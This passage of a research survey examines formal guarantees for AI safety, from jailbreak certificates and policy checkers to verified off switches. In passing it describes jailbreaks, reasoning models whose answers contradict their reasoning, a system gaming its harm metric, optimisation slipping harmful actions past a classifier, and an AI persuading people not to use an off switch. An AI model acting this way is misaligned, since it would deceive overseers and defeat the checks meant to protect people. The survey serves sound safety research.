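A result of this kind differs from a guarantee for every prompt. With D for the population of prompts, h(x) for the probability of a harmful answer to prompt x, and τ for the highest acceptable probability, the two statements are:

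- Over a distribution: if x is drawn at random from D, the chance that h(x) > τ is at most ρ.
- Over all prompts: for every x, h(x) ≤ τ.

If a future model had no risky or open prompts among the 300, up to 1.2% of the population, or about 60 of the 5,000 prompts, could still be risky. A distributional bound is useful if real requests resemble random draws from D, but attackers choose their prompts. They need only one of the 60, or a prompt outside D, such as the same request in another language.

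*Lumos* (2025) has the same limitation on a smaller scale. It uses 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) for each of ten requests. Its upper bound on the probability that Qwen3-4B answers safely was 21% for three of the requests, and its lower bound was below 80% for all ten.

For most general-purpose models, a strong bound over all prompts is probably false as well as unproven. A prompt can contain the forbidden text and ask the model to repeat it, and a model that follows instructions well will often do so.

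Filtering a language model's answers can bound the probability that the whole system gives any particular answer, whatever the prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) does this for chatbots that should keep to one topic. It adds a small language model G, which is trained only on that topic and never receives the prompt. The system releases an answer y only if the main model's probability for y is at most c × G(y), where G(y) is the probability G assigns to y and c is a chosen constant. In a single attempt, the system therefore outputs y with probability at most c × G(y) for every prompt. G(y) is very small for text unlike G's training data.

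This bound applies to one answer at a time. There are so many possible off-topic answers that tiny bounds on each don't add up to a small bound on all of them, and the paper evaluates its certificates on a finite collection of such answers. Off-topic answers also aren't the same as harmful ones, since a medical chatbot can recommend a dangerous dose while staying on topic.

### Checking answers against a written policy

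If an organisation has written rules, a checker can compare each answer with the rules instead of relying on a classifier. Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies whose chatbots answer questions about matters such as refunds or parental leave. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

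1. Language models translate the policy document into logical rules and a list of variables. People can then inspect, test and correct the rules.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into premises and a conclusion, using the same variables.
3. An SMT solver checks whether the rules and premises imply the conclusion (the result is "valid"), contradict it ("invalid") or leave it open ("satisfiable").

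Their example is a park's admission policy, with a low-season price, a discount for seniors, and credits that visitors can buy below face value to cover part of the fee. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough in low season, and the chatbot answers no. Without credits, the visit costs $35.75, so the answer looks right. But a senior who buys $15 of credits for $9 gets a smaller discount and pays only $35.34 in total. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable". Two of Anthropic's models from 2025, used to judge the same answer, labeled it correct.

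The solver's step is a proof, but it relies on a translation into logic that is not proven. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example in which "2 years" of service becomes 2 months in the logic, so the solver reasons correctly from the wrong length of service. The translation can also leave something out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the result might be "valid".

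To catch such errors, the service has several language models translate each answer, and the solver checks whether the translations agree logically. By default, three out of three must support a claim, or the result is "ambiguous". Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, instead translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then compare the two logical versions. A disagreement exposes an error, but the check would miss a condition lost in the first translation, because both versions would lack it. Disagreement can also reveal a fault in the original text. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) found that repeated translation of requirements for medical devices exposed ambiguities.

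AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" but does not describe the test behind the figure. An and colleagues report a similar number, 99.4%, for a measure they call soundness, which is 1 minus the share of all decisions that are false approvals. A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. The measure is much weaker than the soundness of a verifier, which allows no false approvals.

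Their test had 1,131 correct answers and 558 incorrect ones:

| Checker | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |

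The service approved only 15% of the correct answers, and about one approval in 18 was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no solver, approved more than three times as many correct answers and was wrong only slightly more often when it approved. The service's high score therefore comes mostly from approving so few answers. A bank or hospital may want that caution, and an auditor can check the rules that the service returns with each verdict. But a customer would be wrong to read "99%" as the chance that an approved answer is correct. These results come from Amazon's own test, and there appears to be no published independent evaluation.

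### Checking an agent's actions

An agent acts by calling tools, for example to issue a refund or delete a file. A tool call is structured data, with a name and arguments, so a checker can test it against formal rules without translating any prose. Someone has to translate prose only once, when writing the rules, and people can review the result.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses a procedure with proofs in Lean to decide whether a proposed tool call is allowed. The decision depends on a reviewed policy, the system's current state and the history of earlier calls. Without the history, an agent limited to $50 in total refunds could make two refunds of $40. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) automatically translates an agent's instructions and tool descriptions into rules in Amazon's Cedar language. Exact checks reject rules that contradict each other or have no effect,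 but a language model judges whether the rules mean the same as the original instructions, so that part has no proof.

Of these certificates, those for tool calls come closest to a guarantee people could rely on in practice. If every action must pass through the checker, the rule holds for any prompt, including adversarial ones, and for any model. The checker works like a monitor around an aircraft's controller. As *LEANGUARD* acknowledges, the guarantee is relative to the formal policy and to trusted inputs. A rule can limit who receives an email, but it can't easily check whether the email is deceptive.

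### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

None of these methods requires an understanding of how the model works. A separate line of research uses mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain which computation a trained network performs, to shorten proofs about the network.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies small transformers trained to return the largest number in a list. The property is a lower bound on accuracy over all possible lists. Without an explanation of how the network works, the only obvious way to prove such a bound is to run the network on every list. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million, and each additional number in the list multiplies the total by 64.

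The explanation is that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. (Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each item in the list contributes.) In simplified form, a proof can use this as follows:

1. For each pair of numbers, calculate how much more attention the larger one gets.
2. For each number, calculate how far copying it raises its score above the scores of the other numbers.
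3. Show that the other items in the list, with the little attention they get, can't overturn this lead.

The first step involves only 64² = 4,096 pairs. Lists for which the last step fails count as possible errors, so the result is still a valid lower bound on accuracy. A wrong explanation makes the bound low or useless, but the proof remains valid. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations, because a faithful one gives a tighter bound and a shorter proof.

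The main obstacle is noise, the small deviations between a trained network and the explanation of how it works. A proof has to assume that these deviations all push in the worst direction at once. A hundred deviations of up to 0.01 each could then add up to 1, although random ones would typically add up to 0.1 or less. Gross and colleagues found that such errors compound, and they suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case proofs.

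Their networks had one layer and lacked two standard components of language models, feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation. Researchers including Wu and Jaburi have since applied the method to other small networks, including some that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. No proof of this kind covers a model that writes English, or anything close to one.

### The certified properties and alignment requirements

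| Certificate | Inputs covered | What is proved | Requirement it serves | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Every prompt the filter flags, plus up to d added tokens | The procedure rejects the prompt | Refuse harmful requests | Rephrased requests, missed prompts and the model's answers |
| Output bounds | One prompt, or a random sample from a stated population | The probability that a short answer passes an oracle lies in a given range | Avoid harmful answers | Long answers, other prompts and the oracle's mistakes |
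| Policy checks on answers | Each answer, after translation | The translated claim follows from the translated rules | Give correct information | Translation errors and anything without a variable |
| Policy checks on actions | Every tool call that passes through the checker | The call obeys the formal rules | Stay within authorised limits | Harm by permitted actions, and false inputs |
| Compact proofs | Every input to a very small network | Accuracy is at least a given value | Understand and predict the network | Any model of practical size |

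Whether an answer does harm also depends on facts outside the text, such as who reads it and what they already know. An oracle that takes only the answer as input has to give it the same label whether the reader is a locksmith or a burglar. Proposals for system-wide guarantees would include an explicit model of an answer's consequences, but none of the certificates in the table does.

None of them covers honesty either. A policy checker tests whether a claim follows from a company's rules, but a model could make a valid claim even when its own reasoning supported the opposite conclusion. Wadhwa and colleagues measured a similar mismatch in two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They took chains in which the drafted code passed the security check and ran BEAVER on the possible answers. For 22% of these chains in one model and 49% in the other, BEAVER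 proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of containing insecure code. The bounds show that the answers often departed from the reasoning, but they can't show whether the cause was carelessness or an intention to mislead.

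## Whether an alignment requirement can be written as a formal specification

"Do not harm people" concerns what happens in the world after a system acts, so a formula for it has to describe consequences, which existing certificates for language models leave out. People can write such a formula for a particular system once they decide what counts as harm, over what period and compared with what, but each decision excludes something the plain sentence covered. Researchers disagree about whether what remains can support a useful guarantee for advanced AI. The formal guarantees that have worked so far cover narrow limits on what a system can do.

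### Turning "do not harm people" into a formula

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to set the daily dose of a blood thinner, which prevents strokes but makes serious bleeding more likely. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 similar patients over a year, assuming that no patient has both a stroke and a bleed.

| Treatment | Strokes | Serious bleeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 50 | 10 | 60 |
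| Doctors' usual dose | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| AI system's dose | 15 | 35 | 50 |

A usable formula has to limit a probability, P(H) ≤ δ, where H is the event that a patient comes to harm and δ is the highest acceptable chance. It can't forbid every stroke and bleed, because some patients have them whatever the clinic does.

Someone then has to say which events belong to H. If H includes only bleeds, the harm that the drug itself causes, the system does best by giving no drug, and 50 patients have strokes. If H includes both bleeds and strokes, it still leaves out bruises, anxiety and the burden of weekly blood tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls harm a vague predicate because people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed at all.

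H also needs a time limit. A limit of 30 days misses a bleed in the sixth week, while over a century every patient dies, whatever the dose. A longer period also weakens the guarantee, because the environment model has more time to go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If a system provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the system meets the specification in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 per day, that is 97% for 30 days, 69% for a year and 3% for ten years. (The true figure may be higher, since an error in the model need not lead to harm.)

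The verdict on the AI system depends on the alternative. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan of a British research programme, suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. One way to write this is

P(H | AI system's dose) − P(H | no drug) ≤ δ

The left side is 0.050 − 0.060 = −0.010, so the system passes even with δ = 0. If the alternative is the doctors' usual dose, the difference is +0.005 and the system fails. A rescue robot that does nothing while a swimmer drowns would also pass if the alternative were doing nothing.

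These totals don't show which patients the drug harmed. Of the 35 who bleed on the AI system's dose, up to ten might have bled without the drug, so it caused between 25 and 35 of the bleeds. Records can't show the exact number, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it in the same year. A formula about harm to individuals therefore needs a causal model of what would have happened to each patient without the drug.

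People also have to decide whose judgement counts. If a stroke is w times as bad as a bleed, the AI system's dose has a harm score of 15w + 35 and the usual dose 20w + 25, so the AI system's dose is better only when w is above 2. Patients will disagree about w. People may also disagree about when to judge an action. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that negligence law judges an action by what people could have known at the time. If only the eventual consequences count, an AI system that invented the transformer in 2000 could become misaligned decades later if transformers contributed to a disaster.

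Finally, the formula can refer only to what the environment model contains. If the model has variables only for blood tests, ages and doses, the formula cannot refer to a cyclist hit by a patient who faints while driving. A developer could avoid modelling consequences by requiring that the system never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require reading the system's beliefs from its network, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider difficult. Checking a rule against lying would also require reading the system's beliefs.

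With all these choices made, the requirement might become, for every patient record s,

P_M(H_T | s, AI system's dose) − P_M(H_T | s, usual dose) ≤ δ

where M is the environment model and H_T is the event that a stroke or serious bleed occurs within the period T. A verifier can work with this. But it is a statement about two kinds of event, in one model, and a system under pressure to satisfy it may find ways that the clinic would hate. If the clinic counts only the bleeds it records, sending patients elsewhere for emergency care improves the figures.

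### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 researchers that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a general way to obtain guarantees about consequences. It has three components:

- An environment model, which they call a world model, predicts what would happen as a result of the AI system's output.
- A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable.
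- A verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification in the model.

The verifier has to approve each of the AI system's outputs before that output can affect the world. In the clinic, the verifier would check a proposed dose before any patient received it. It can do this without analysing the network, because a dose is a single number no matter how many parameters the network has.

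The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification in the model. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and weaker still is an estimate of that bound that becomes exact only as the computation grows without limit. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | Environment model | Safety specification | Verifier |
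|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
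| 4 | Models with proofs that they soundly simplify physics | Logic with learned components for some concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
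| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failure is likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a measure of what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The scales are separate, so Level 4 in one column does not correspond to Level 4 in another. Strong guarantees require a verifier of at least Level 8. The BEAVER bounds on language models' answers would be near the top of the verifier scale, but they have no environment model. The clinic's formula is a Level 3 specification. For a general-purpose assistant, "Do not harm people" would need a Level 6 or 7 specification, and nobody has written one.

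### What the Safeguarded AI programme has built and changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million. In 2024, its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first, aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's outputs.

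ARIA has since changed much of the plan. In November 2025 it stopped an £18 million strand on specialised machine learning just before selecting a team. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The agency then dropped a funding round for physical systems because, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

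The £18 million now funds open-source tools, still in development, that will let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. In an earlier project, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 professionals in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. The new plan's first application is cybersecurity. ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. The first call for teams closed in July 2026, and ARIA has not yet announced the winners. The programme ends in late 2027.

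ARIA attributes its change of plan to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, so the change is not evidence that specifying harm proved too hard. The programme will now mostly test the approach on software, where specifications are easiest to write. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people's trust will increasingly depend on specifications and assumptions.

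### Objections about modelling the world

A guarantee about consequences is only as reliable as its environment model. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that adequate models cannot be built in practice for the threats that matter most. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Scientists at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at that resolution would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

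Dickson illustrates what formal verification does achieve with the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out internal faults in its software. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. Removing every software fault would therefore cut a failure rate of 50% to about 40%.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes gaps between a property, the specification meant to ensure it, the implementation and reality. Hatfield-Dodds argues that adding an environment model only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that the model matches the world, and would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why.

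One reply is that a model can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour. The model permits a whole set of behaviours instead of predicting one, and the verifier has to check them all. Suppose that up to 10 milligrams a day of the clinic's drug is safe, and that patients sometimes take their daily dose twice by mistake. If the model allows for both cases, the verifier approves prescriptions of up to 5 milligrams a day without predicting who will make this mistake. The drawback is that a patient who needs 8 milligrams gets too little.

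This reply answers the objection that people and other complex systems are unpredictable, provided someone knows a limit on what those systems can do. It doesn't answer Dickson's objection about biology, because the limit of 10 milligrams comes from incomplete medical knowledge. For an unfamiliar virus, a cautious model would have to allow for the worst case, so the verifier would approve nothing.

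Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a model makes them explicit. This partly answers Hatfield-Dodds, because people can challenge a written assumption more easily than an unstated one. The work on ACAS Xu is a better answer, because Bak and Tran's idealised model revealed collisions that random simulation had missed. A crude model can reveal real faults even if it can't support a proof of safety.

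Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate models of the world must be possible. But people may be unable to extract or audit a model inside a neural network, and a system can do great damage that it didn't predict.

Narrower tasks need much simpler models. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both criticize the idea of proving that synthetic DNA is safe for humans. A reader commented on Dickson's post that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested something easier, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires comparing sequences with a list rather than simulating the body, but it gives no protection against pathogens missing from the list. The reader is only partly right, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI agent that verifies, for any given sequence, that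 the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson's criticism applies in full to that proposal.

### Objections about writing down what people want

Even with a perfect model of the world, we would still have to decide what to forbid. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from the software verification company Galois, distinguishes systems that are expensive to verify from systems that nobody can specify. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) are in the first group. Their specifications use simple mathematics, are easy to reason about, and describe a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. The people involved agree on these specifications, which stay much the same when the system changes.

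PDF does not belong to this group, even though it has a published standard and many working readers. Users blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Galois could not say whether most files in a large collection were good or bad. After several years of work, its formal specification still didn't describe how real readers behave or settle how they should.

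Harm meets these criteria less well than PDF does. It has no clear boundary, because the effects of an action can spread to anyone. People disagree about what counts as harm, and their views change.

Galois' objection applies mainly to complete specifications of systems that already exist. Engineers can design a new component to be verifiable, such as a document format whose readers must reject every irregular file, though Galois doubts that starting every system from a rigorous specification would be worth the cost. They can also prove one property of a system that has no full specification. The checker built into the programming language Rust guarantees that a program written in the safe part of the language has no memory errors. This guarantee would hold for a browser, even though nobody can specify what a browser is. Neither method produces a definition of harm, and the people who might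 be harmed can't be redesigned to make verification easier.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a more philosophical case against any fixed formal statement of human values, whether it is written by hand or learned. It combines three problems:

- Facts about what people do don't determine what they ought to do. If patients often skip their tablets, the records don't show whether they have good reasons.
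- Some values have no common scale. A system can keep avoiding strokes and avoiding bleeds as separate goals, but it still has to choose one dose, and that choice sets a weight between them.
- Capable systems change the situations in which people apply their concepts. A rule about consent may require a user's explicit approval. If an assistant later becomes so trusted that users approve whatever it suggests, the rule still holds but no longer protects them.

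Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. Collecting more data on people's choices doesn't help if those choices reflect conflicting values, and data recorded in old terms doesn't capture a concept that has since split into two.

The second problem is more serious for a full ranking of outcomes than for a safety limit. Patients who disagree about whether strokes or bleeds are worse can all reject a dose of 100 milligrams. Spizzirri also accepts fixed specifications for bounded tools that people monitor from outside, so the argument is against autonomous systems whose specification nobody can revise, not proofs about narrow tasks. But allowing revision makes verification more work, because a proof applies to one version of a specification. Every change requires a new proof, and someone has to decide who may make the change.

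### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several recent papers argue that verifying alignment is impossible for mathematical reasons. It helps to separate two statements:

- No general procedure exists: no verifier can correctly decide, for every system S, whether S is safe.
- This system cannot be verified: for one particular S, nobody can prove that it is safe.

The theorems show that no verifier can correctly decide for every system whether it is harmless, but it doesn't follow that no particular system can be proved harmless. In the standard argument, for any program Q, one can build a system that runs Q and then does something harmful. This system does harm exactly when Q finishes, so a verifier that was right about every such system could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. But if Q is a loop that obviously never ends,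 the system built from it is easy to prove harmless.

The theorem rules out a verifier that can decide every system developers might build. A sound verifier is still possible if it answers "unknown" for systems it can't decide, but developers would then have to build systems it can decide.

Großmann collects results by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) and, from 2026, by Agarwal, by Bergsträßer and colleagues and by Ball and colleagues. Each depends on an assumption that a particular project may be able to avoid:

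| Source | Result | Assumption | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | No procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm | The systems are expressive enough to run any program | Approving only actions with a proof |
| Agarwal | Deciding an alignment property is NP-hard for feed-forward networks | The procedure must handle the worst case | Proofs about particular networks |
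| Agarwal | Finite observations can't generally certify a property over unlimited inputs | The evidence is observed behaviour | Proofs from the weights or the code |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | Verifying simple properties of one type of transformer can take exponential memory | Idealised attention, and the worst case | Proofs about easier cases, or about outputs |
| Ball and colleagues | No efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones for some models | The researchers construct those models | Filters for other models, and limits on actions |

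Hardness results describe the worst case. Reluplex proved property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks even though the general verification problem is NP-complete. Großmann agrees that hardness results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, and uses them only to argue against general guarantees for open-ended use.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) draws the much stronger conclusion that safe and highly capable AI faces fundamental barriers, and that no AI system can be safety-critical in the traditional engineering sense. Yao assumes that systems can produce any pattern of yes/no answers on a large set of inputs, that safety must hold for every input, that risk never falls as alignment error rises, and that the acceptable error approaches zero as systems become more capable. The paper lists this last point as an assumption but also presents it as a theorem.

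Yao shows that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which is a worst-case result. A single unsafe input is enough to disprove safety, but most theorists believe that some true instances of coNP-complete problems have no short proof. Yao also claims that safe systems have measure zero, so a system with randomly chosen weights would almost certainly be unsafe. This can't hold for every safety property. The two-neuron grain network stays above zero with a margin of 0.2, so every network with slightly different weights also has the property, and the set of these networks has positive measure. Yao's claim concerns rules that depend on facts absent from the training data. Even then, a developer may be able to build a system that belongs to a set of measure zero. For example, networks that completely ignore a patient's surname have measure zero, but a developer can obtain one by disconnecting that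 input.

Yao also argues that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, so they can't list the rules for doing it safely either. An example from Dalrymple and colleagues suggests otherwise. Nobody can write down rules for playing chess brilliantly, but the rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program can check that every move a neural network makes is legal. A limit on behaviour can be far simpler than the behaviour itself. Galois and Spizzirri ask whether this is true of harm, and complexity theory doesn't resolve the question.

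Großmann also objects, again without relying on complexity, that a group of AI systems can be unsafe even if each system is safe. For example, if every clinic's AI system orders a sensible reserve of a scarce drug, the supply may run out even though every system met its own specification.

### Specifications learned from people

If nobody can write the formula, a computer might learn it from human judgements. Reward learning uses people's choices to infer a numerical measure of what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data can't determine the measure uniquely, even in unlimited amounts.

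In the clinic example, suppose that the doctors always prefer their usual dose to the other two options and want to minimise total harm, with a stroke counting w times as much as a bleed. Preferring the usual dose to no drug implies that 20w + 25 is at most 50w + 10, so w is at least 0.5. Preferring it to the AI system's dose implies that w is at most 2. More decisions of the same kind would not narrow this range. A cautious verifier could require a dose to be at least as good as the usual one for every w from 0.5 to 2, but the AI system's dose would then fail, and the clinic would gain nothing from the system.

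A proof that uses a learned specification inherits its errors. Let Ĥ be the harm that a learned classifier recognises and H the harm that people would recognise. If a verifier proves that P(Ĥ) ≤ δ, then

P(H) ≤ δ + P(H occurs but the classifier misses it)

The proof does not bound the last term. Developers can estimate it on test data, but the estimate may not hold once a system starts searching for high-scoring actions. Suppose that 2% of possible actions are harmful, and that the classifier catches 99% of these and passes every harmless action. About one approved action in 4,900 is then harmful. Suppose the system draws 10,000 approved actions at random and chooses the one that best achieves its task. If harmful shortcuts score higher than harmless actions, the system will choose a harmful action about 87% of the time, even though the proof that every chosen action passed the classifier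 remains valid.

### Many partial requirements

In practice, developers often use many small requirements instead of one definition. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) turns this practice into a theory. Each requirement has a loss function ℓ that scores the system's mistakes, a distribution D of situations, and a highest acceptable average loss τ. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover how closely its driving resembles a human's on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in dangerous situations. Exceeding the first requirement can't make up for failing the second, because the system gets no extra credit once it meets a requirement.

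The developer trains the system on some requirements and tests it on others drawn at random from the same population. If it does well on the new ones, it has probably learned something that they have in common. The measure of failure on each requirement is the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds τ, or zero if it doesn't. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the difference between average failure in the population and in training the misalignment gap. Their first theorem shows how much testing is enough to estimate the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

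N = 8 log(4/δ) / ε² new requirements, and k = 1/ε examples for each requirement tested

Both numbers are rounded up, and all losses and thresholds must lie between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the developer needs 3,506 new requirements. The total, including tests on training requirements, is 70,120 examples. For ε = 0.01, the number of new requirements rises to about 350,000. A more elaborate method in the paper needs fewer examples.

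The theorem applies to any system, however it was trained, as long as the developer finalizes the system before the test. But it gives only an average across requirements. Even with no failures in training and an estimated gap of zero, an error of 0.1 would allow complete failure on a tenth of the requirements. If one requirement in 5,000 concerned a catastrophe, complete failure on it would add just 0.0002 to the average.

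Someone also has to supply thousands of requirements that represent what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's method measures the specification gap only within the population of requirements that people have written. If every writer overlooks the same danger, it will be missing from both the training and the test, and the method can't detect it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose faithful requirements and when success will carry over to new ones.

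### Proofs of limited properties

Some useful properties don't mention harm. For example, the clinic could prove that no dose above 5 milligrams reaches the pharmacy without a nurse's signature. This property concerns ordinary software around the AI system, has a clear boundary and requires no model of the human body. It holds even if the AI system is faulty or hostile. However, it would still allow a dose of 5 milligrams for a patient who should have none.

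Dalrymple and colleagues list similar properties as early goals, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in certain places, stop after a set time or obey a remote off switch. Some practical evidence for this approach comes from an American defence programme, cited by Ammann, in which verified components, including the microkernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter.

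These properties can secure parts of an alignment requirement. For a system to stay under human control, people need a working off switch. Engineers can specify that the hardware must stop within a second of receiving a signed command, and a proof that it does would rule out one way of losing control. People would still have to notice that something was wrong, and the system might persuade them not to press the switch.

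## Checking the assumptions of a proof after deployment

Even a proof about an off switch assumes that the wiring stays intact and that the signed command reaches the hardware. These assumptions can become false years after verification. Engineers can't guarantee in advance that they will always hold, but they can check many of them while the system runs and prepare for cases where one fails.

### Why nobody can certify that the gaps are closed

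Krentsel and colleagues argue, for separate reasons, that nobody can certify the model gap or the requirement gap as closed in an open, changing world. To certify an environment model, someone would have to show that it omits nothing that affects the outcome. Reasoning within the model can't show this, because any omissions would lie outside it. Enlarging the model raises the same question about the larger model, as Hatfield-Dodds also objected. If the grain store adds the moisture meter's error to its model, someone can still ask about the gate that directs the grain, and then about a leak in the silo roof.

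Testing the system in the real world doesn't establish that the assumptions will always hold either. Some conditions are too rare, costly or dangerous to test, and others don't exist yet. For example, a program may run correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it. A system can also change its own surroundings. Farmers who learn where the meter takes its sample may start putting their driest grain there.

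The requirement gap stays open because people can often judge a particular result more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgement, and because they keep learning what they want. A company may realise only after an AI agent has paid its first four-figure refund that it wanted a person to approve such payments. Recording a verdict on every possible situation would require a complete list of situations, which is again a complete environment model. A program that learned to predict people's verdicts would have the same weakness as other learned specifications, since past verdicts don't settle every new case.

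This is an informal argument about certainty, and it doesn't establish how large the gaps are in any given system. Krentsel and colleagues also describe an exception, an 8-bit adder whose users only need it to output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of whole numbers x and y from 0 to 255. For example, 200 and 100 give 44. The model can include all 65,536 pairs and the exact rules of the logic gates.

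Both gaps close for the adder because everyone has agreed to care only about this property and to treat the gates as ideal. If someone also cares whether the answer arrives on time or whether the chip works in hot weather, the requirement and the model must both cover more, and each may again leave something out. Formal mathematics is nearly as simple a case as the adder because the relevant world is the formal system itself, although people can still translate a conjecture into the wrong formula.

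### Deriving a monitor from the proof

For software that controls something physical, there is a systematic way to check the environment model during use. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, turn a safety proof into a monitor, a small program that runs alongside the system and compares its behaviour with the model. They start from a proof in differential dynamic logic, the language that Teuber and colleagues used for control envelopes:

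1. Engineers prove that the model is safe. The model repeats a cycle in which the controller chooses an action and the physics then runs for at most ε seconds.
2. They write x for the measured values at one check and x⁺ for the values at the next, and ask a theorem prover to show that the model could have gone from x to x⁺.
3. The prover can't show this for every x and x⁺, because the model rules some changes out. It simplifies the statement until only arithmetic conditions on x and x⁺ remain. These conditions are the monitor.
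4. While the system runs, the monitor puts the measured values into the conditions. If one fails, the system switches to a fallback action that the engineers have proved safe in the model.

All the difficult reasoning happens before deployment, and the check itself is a short calculation. (To keep rounding from producing a false pass, Mitsch and Platzer calculate with intervals that are sure to contain the exact values.)

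By the main theorem, the current state is safe if the model is provably safe, the system started in a state that the proof covers, and every pair of successive measurements has passed the monitor. Each pass means that the model could have made the same step, so an unbroken series of passes is a possible run of the model, and the proof covers every run.

This theorem concerns only the moments of measurement, and a check of past movement may come too late. Mitsch and Platzer therefore derive three monitors:

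- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors or brakes.
- The model monitor checks whether the latest movement agrees with the model.
- The prediction monitor checks whether a command would keep the system safe until the next check, even if the physics departs from the model by up to a stated amount.

Without some limit on that departure, no monitor can guarantee safety between checks.

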